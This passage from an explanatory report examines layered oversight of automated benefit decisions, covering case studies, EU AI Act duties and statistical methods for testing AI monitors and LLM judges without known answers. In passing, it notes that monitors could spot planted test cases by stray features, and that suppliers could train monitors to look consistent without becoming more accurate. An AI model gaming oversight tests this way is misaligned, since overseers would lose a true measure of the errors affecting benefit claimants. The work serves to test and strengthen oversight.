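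Suppose one monitor flags 90 of the city's 100 wrong decisions each month, and officials correct only a third of those, or 30. If the city adds a second, independent monitor with the same detection rate and counts a flag from either one, the two flag 99, but officials still correct only 33. If the city instead keeps one monitor and gets officials to correct two-thirds of the flagged decisions, they correct 60.

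Corrections stalled for different reasons. PJM's monitor could not change the limits itself. The organ committee could act against an OPO, but it accepted the OPO's justification. In Australia, the department that had to stop the scheme was also recovering the money. HRSA's directive, by contrast, came from outside the network, applied to every OPO and set a deadline of 31 March 2025 for a plan.

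The city could require a named official to answer every finding about a general fault within 30 days, by correcting the fault, appealing or publishing reasons for rejecting the finding. A program could check that deadline, as it does for reviews of suspended grants. But it couldn't check whether the reasons were good, so an outside body would also need the power to pause the disputed part of the scheme.

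### What these cases cannot show

These four cases have extensive public records and are not a random sample, so they can't show how often layered oversight works. Errors that no layer ever found are missing from the record. Those errors have no discovery date to include in the average delay, so the true average could be much longer than these cases suggest.

The organ figures probably have such a gap, because analysts could count the allocations that OPOs had marked with codes for skipping patients but could not reliably reconstruct offers made by phone or acceptances that someone later changed to refusals. Likewise, Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could use one hospital's data to look inside the algorithm. An equally biased algorithm at a company that shared nothing could have remained in use.

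Successful oversight is also hard to see. When the three pivotal supplier test stops an owner from charging an excessive price, no inquiry follows. None of the cases includes a comparable system with fewer layers, so they can't show how much harm the existing layers prevented.

The transplant network was defending its record to its regulator, and PJM's monitor was arguing against PJM, so both had an interest in how they described events. Australia's Royal Commission knew how Robodebt had ended, which makes the early objections look more decisive than they may have seemed to officials who received them among many others. But those objections included legal advice and repeated tribunal decisions, so hindsight is only part of the reason they look decisive.

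### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats as *high-risk* any AI system that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, such as a public agency that uses it:

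| Responsible | Main duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it | 14 |
| Provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, under a written plan | 72 |
| Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days at most | 73 |
| Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 26 |
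| Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 26 |
| Public deployer | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 27 |

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that decide on public benefits (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

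Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agencies already have a more modest duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, and that national authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Systems already in use may have longer to comply, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers and public authorities until August 2030 to adapt existing high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities.

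The Act does not require several independent monitors for benefit decisions, so a single competent overseer could be enough. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, and it allows some exceptions. The Act also says overseers must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, though awareness alone may not prevent overreliance.

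These requirements might not have applied to Robodebt. The Act's introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and averaging an annual income is such a rule. The requirements would apply to a model that learns from data, like the health-care algorithm, if a public authority used it to decide who received essential care.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system, and to inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is stronger than a duty to consider a recommendation. However, the agency itself first judges whether it has such a reason, and Australia's department had rejected a tribunal's reasoning. The national authority can investigate on its own initiative and order a correction, but only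 after it learns of the problem.

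## How can the whole arrangement be tested when the right answers are unknown?

If an agency's monitors pass nearly every decision, the agency may see no reason to suspend its system, even if the monitors are all making the same mistake. To find out whether they are, it has to test them together, usually without knowing which decisions are right.

### What agreement can show

When two monitors disagree about a decision, one of them must be wrong, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out the consequences of this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. Suppose two monitors judge the same 100 refusals and disagree on 30. Exactly one monitor is wrong in each disagreement, so at least one monitor made 15 or more mistakes. If the city requires 90% accuracy from each, it knows that at least one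 has failed, even without knowing any of the right answers.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into alarms that never go off falsely but can greatly understate a problem. In one example, two graders, GPT-4 and a vote among the dataset's authors, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 declared three ties and the vote declared ten. The totals alone prove that one of the graders was right less than about 46% of the time on some type of verdict, but GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties when judged against human experts.

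Counting how often monitors agree would not expose a shared weakness either. Suppose two of the city's monitors each miss 10 of the 100 wrong decisions a month, and their false alarms are independent. If their misses are also independent, about 9,509 decisions pass both monitors. If they share the weakness on irregular incomes, about 9,515 do. This total varies by chance by about 20 from month to month, so the city would not notice the extra six.

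Agreement is still evidence, but its strength varies with the task. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven AI judges decided whether a model's final answer in a conversation matched a reference answer. Two people labelled 400 of these conversations without seeing the judges' votes. The human verdict matched 99.1% of the judges' unanimous verdicts and 94.8% of the split ones. Kohli's nine judges, by contrast, were wrong on 9.1% of the sentence pairs on which they all agreed. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems, from a set of 198 in science, that a panel of models appeared to get unanimously wrong. It sets two aside and traces the other four to conventions or assumptions that the models shared, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole.

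To learn how far it can trust agreement, the city needs another source of information, and each available test relies on an assumption:

| Test | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Plant wrong decisions | The planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones |
| Compare which errors two monitors catch | Catching an error with one monitor doesn't change the chance that the other catches it |
| Audit a random sample | The auditors can recognise a wrong decision |
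| Estimate accuracy from the monitors' votes | The monitors make their errors independently |
| Look for contradictions | Exactly one of two opposite claims is true |

### Planting wrong decisions

A *seeded error* is a wrong decision that the city introduces on purpose, much as the restaurant owner in Rahman's example secretly takes money from the till. Staff alter some applications or decisions, mix them in with the ordinary ones and make sure the payment system ignores them. They then count how many get past every monitor.

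If the monitors' true joint miss rate is p, the chance that together they catch all n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if they do catch every planted error, the city can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate on such errors is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30.

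| Planted errors, with no joint misses | Upper limit on the joint miss rate | Real errors missed per month, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

If three independent monitors each miss 10% of problems, the product rule predicts that all three will miss 0.1% of them. Showing that the joint miss rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 test cases with no joint misses, or 1,000 hours of work if staff need 20 minutes to prepare a convincing case. A single joint miss raises the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so the city would then need about 4,700 cases to make the same claim.

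The calculation is misleading if the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. In the example with irregular incomes, two monitors have a joint miss rate of 6.8%, although each misses only 2% of the easy wrong decisions. If staff plant 300 errors, all easy, there is an 89% chance that the monitors together catch every one. The city would then conclude that the joint miss rate is below 1%.

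The city can reduce this problem by copying errors that appeals and audits have uncovered, and by reporting the results for each kind separately. With five kinds of error, a 1% limit for each requires 1,500 planted cases. However, staff cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. The monitors may also recognise planted files by an accidental feature, such as an unusual reference number. Staff can also measure false alarms by planting correct decisions that look suspicious.

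### Comparing what two monitors catch

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a wood by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch probably contained half of all the animals. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested this method on faults in software documents, with inspectors in place of traps. The basic formula is

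estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each inspector found, and m is the number that both found.

Suppose monitor A catches 80 wrong decisions and monitor B catches 60, with 48 in common, and caseworkers confirm them all. B caught 60% of the errors A caught. If it also caught 60% of all errors, there were 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100, in total. Together the monitors found 92, so 8 would remain undetected.

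Now suppose there were 150 errors. B then caught only 40% of all errors, but still 60% of those that A caught, because both monitors tend to catch the same easy ones. Independent monitors would have had 32 errors in common instead of 48. 58 errors remain unseen instead of 8. The city can't tell the two situations apart, because it has the same three numbers in both.

Monitors that specialise in different errors make the formula overestimate the total. If there were 100 errors, and A and B together caught all of them but had only 40 in common, the formula would give 120.

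Briand and colleagues applied several versions of the method to real inspections of requirements documents and compared the estimates with the actual number of faults. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. The researchers recommend the *jackknife estimator*, a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. For two monitors, its simplest form takes the number of errors found so far and adds half the number that only one monitor caught. A and B found 92 errors between them, including 44 that only one of them caught, so the estimate rises to 92 + 22 = 114, which is better than 100 but still well short of 150.

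When monitors probably share weaknesses, the city can treat the basic estimate as a likely minimum. If even 8 unseen errors would be too many, the city has reason to act.

### Auditing a random sample

If human auditors re-examine a random sample of decisions, hard cases enter the sample as often as they occur, and the auditors do not depend on any monitor to find errors. To measure the joint miss rate, they should concentrate on decisions that no monitor flagged.

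Rereading unflagged decisions to find missed errors is slow when errors are rare. Suppose three monitors leave about 9,320 decisions a month unflagged, and five or six of these are wrong, as in the example with irregular incomes. Rereading 600 of them at ten minutes each would take caseworkers 100 hours, and they would most likely find no errors. By the 3/n rule, they could then say only that the monitors miss fewer than 47 wrong decisions a month. Lowering that limit to ten would mean rereading about 2,800 decisions, which would take some 470 hours. Among that many, they would probably find an error or two, which would raise the limit again.

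An auditor who rereads the file may accept the same forged payslip that the monitors accepted, so some audits need separate evidence, such as a call to the employer or a home visit. If that takes an hour per household, checking all 2,800 cases would take 2,800 hours. The city could therefore use planted errors for most routine testing and reserve visits for a small sample, mainly to find kinds of error it hadn't thought to plant.

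A sample read by people can show how often automated classifiers are wrong together. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) asked how much private grant money to US universities was for research. Tax filings contained 121,070 different descriptions of what grants were for. A rule-based program and three language models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini) classified all of them, and three people independently read a sample of 651. All three language models were wrong on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

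Totals for research based on the machine readings alone ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Koomullil corrected the readings by measuring their errors in the human sample and weighting each sampled text by the dollars it represented. After this correction, eight sets of predictions gave totals within $0.4 billion of one another. A modest human sample can therefore correct a machine count, even though agreement among machines cannot establish whether the count is right.

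But the three human readers also disagreed. They gave the same answer on only 77% of the texts and settled the other 152 by discussion. The estimated total moved by up to $3.93 billion depending on whose labels Koomullil used. All three models were wrong on 25 texts under the agreed labels, but on 59 under the first reader's. Some apparent shared errors may therefore come from the auditor's own reading. In the city, two auditors should rarely disagree about whether an income is below £2,000, but they could often disagree about whether a household has a safe place to live. The city should have at least two people judge such cases independently and report how often they differ.

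An audit can be more efficient if it favours cases where the monitors are likely to be wrong and much money is at stake. With 100 human labels, one such method in Koomullil's tests had a typical error 42% smaller than a method that chose texts by dollar amount alone. The comparison doesn't account for the hours spent labelling. The margins of error became too narrow when some texts had almost no chance of selection, and giving every text a minimum chance improved them. The city also needs such a minimum, because the decisions that all its monitors confidently pass look safest but may contain errors that the monitors share.

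### Estimating accuracy from votes alone

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patients' true conditions are unknown. The paper applies the method to five anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

For the city, the method would first treat the majority verdict on each decision as probably right. It would use those verdicts to estimate how often each monitor misses errors and raises false alarms. It would then judge every decision again, giving more weight to the monitors that seem more accurate, and repeat both steps until the estimates stopped changing.

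*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains that estimating monitors' error rates without knowing the right answers takes at least three monitors. With three, there are seven unknowns: three miss rates, three false alarm rates and the share of decisions that are wrong. Three monitors can produce eight patterns of flags and passes, and because the counts of these patterns must add up to the total number of decisions, only seven of the counts are independent. With two monitors, there are five unknowns but only three independent counts.

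The method also assumes that the monitors make their errors independently, both among the wrong decisions and among the right ones. If they don't, it may attribute errors to the wrong monitor. Suppose A and B accept eight forged payslips, while C calls the employers and flags all eight. The calculation tends to count C's correct flags as false alarms and overestimate the accuracy of A and B.

Walter and Irwig describe a real case in which three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening around the lungs. The second radiologist missed an estimated 36% of cases, while the others missed about 24% and 25%. The second also had an estimated false alarm rate more than three times as high. The second radiologist may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other, and nobody could tell which explanation was right.

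Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, measured the effect in simulations, where they knew the truth. Each simulated patient had four related blood tests and one independent test, a bacterial culture, which wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy people. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients. An analysis that assumed independence then overestimated the culture's false alarm rate, and its 95% intervals for that rate contained the true value in only about 8% of the simulations. The mistaken assumption distorted the estimated error rates of the blood tests much less.

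Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors, even if researchers are unsure that there are any. But *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst has to know which tests depend on one another. A city with a record of which monitors use payroll data has a good start. With only three monitors, all seven numbers are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so none are left to estimate dependence or even check for it. Four monitors allow a check, but Walter and Irwig warn that it may miss a real problem.

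### Contradictions that expose a shared error

A monitor that accepts two opposite claims must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) uses this to find errors that two AI models share. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, we know without doing the arithmetic that they have accepted the same false one.

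The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, both reject the true claim and accept the false one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. A shared flip contains no contradiction, so it looks the same as agreement on the truth.

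It has been proved that no method can establish a higher minimum rate of shared errors from the verdicts alone. Swapping which claim in a pair is true would turn a shared error into a shared correct answer without changing any verdict. For the same reason, the verdicts can never show that shared errors are rare. The only guaranteed upper limit on that rate is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim, which is usually most pairs.

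The researchers tested 15 models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews, and gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. They read each model's verdict in two ways. One was the probability it gave to answering "yes". The other was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones by the model's internal activations. The models were biased towards "yes", so the figures below for answers adjust the threshold until the answers accept as many claims as the probes do:

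| Measure | Answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation between the models' errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Jointly accepted claims that are false, on three datasets | 8–37% | 5–22% |
| Minimum that the floor proves for those datasets | 2–11% | 0.5–5% |
| Share of all shared errors that the floor reveals | 30–78% | 5–77% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the answers because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated. They also left fewer contradictions to find, because their training included both claims of each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the floor revealed only 5% of the shared errors of one type of probe, and 73% were shared flips. A low floor is therefore not evidence that a pair of monitors is safe. If the city rewarded suppliers for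 a low floor, they could train their monitors to be consistent without making them more accurate.

Choosing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the least correlated pair could give worse results. On simple facts, both models in that pair accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because the less correlated models were also less accurate.

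Gorbett and colleagues also checked the Dawid–Skene method. They used its estimate of the more accurate model's error rate as a ceiling on joint errors, since two models can't share more errors than the better one makes. On the film reviews, the true share of joint errors exceeded this ceiling for about two-thirds of the model pairs.

The floor shows that shared errors exist, but not which other agreements are wrong. The researchers trained a detector on labelled examples to find those. Given one shared error and one true claim that both models had accepted, it ranked the error as more suspicious about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets this fell to around 65%, and for some pairs the ranking was worse than chance. A simpler score, which needs labels only to train the probes, ranks claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. When reviewers checked the 10% of claims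 that this score ranked as most suspicious, 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random sample. The city could use such a score to direct some of its audits if it has access to its monitors' activations.

### Paired grant applications

The city can look for the same kind of contradiction with two versions of one application that are identical except that one records the household as eligible and the other as ineligible. Each monitor checks the versions separately so that it can't compare them. Exactly one version contains a wrong decision, and the city doesn't need to know which.

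Suppose the city does this with 1,000 applications, and all three monitors pass both versions of 12 of them. The monitors have then jointly missed at least 12 wrong decisions, so the city knows, without a caseworker reading any files, that their joint miss rate in this test is at least 1.2%.

The test would usually miss a forged payslip. All three monitors would pass the version that calls the household eligible and flag the other, so their answers would be consistent but wrong. The test would also miss the error if every monitor misread irregular incomes in the same way. It mainly exposes monitors that accept whatever decision they see. Reviewers can have the same fault when they look at a recommendation first.

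The pairs need careful wording because, as Gorbett and colleagues warn, the guarantee fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false. "Pay the grant" and "refuse the grant" would be a bad pair, because the city can rightly refuse an eligible household when the money has run out. "The household is eligible" and "the household is not eligible" would be safer, provided the rules give a definite answer. The reversed decisions may also be easier to spot than the allocator's real mistakes, so the 1.2% is a minimum for the test cases and not for the city's ordinary work.

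### Testing everything together, and testing it again

Testing each monitor separately can't reveal the joint miss rate. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10 of every 100 wrong decisions, and only one gets past both. B's supplier then updates its model, and B misses only eight, but A also misses six of those eight. The number of wrong decisions that get past both monitors has risen from one to six in every 100, even though B's own miss rate has fallen.

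The test should also include every step between the allocator's decision and its correction. If staff hand planted files directly to the monitors, they won't notice when the queue that normally delivers files drops attachments. A planted error should count as caught only when somebody has corrected the decision, because caseworkers may not have time to read the flag a monitor raises.

A result applies only to the arrangement the city tested. A new model, data source, eligibility rule or voting rule can change which errors the monitors share. Rerunning old planted cases through software takes little effort, but the cases are less useful as tests if staff have used them to improve the monitors. Yang's rules, for example, did far worse on the one collection of actions not used to develop them. The city should therefore keep some cases away from the people who build and adjust the monitors, and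 regularly add new ones.

Results from small monthly tests can be pooled if the arrangement stays the same. With 25 planted errors a month and no joint misses, the city has 300 cases after a year, enough to support the 1% limit. If a supplier replaces a model after six months, the first 150 cases apply only to the old arrangement, and the next 150 support a limit of only 2%. To restore the 1% limit, the city would have to run the first 150 through the new arrangement and again find no joint misses.
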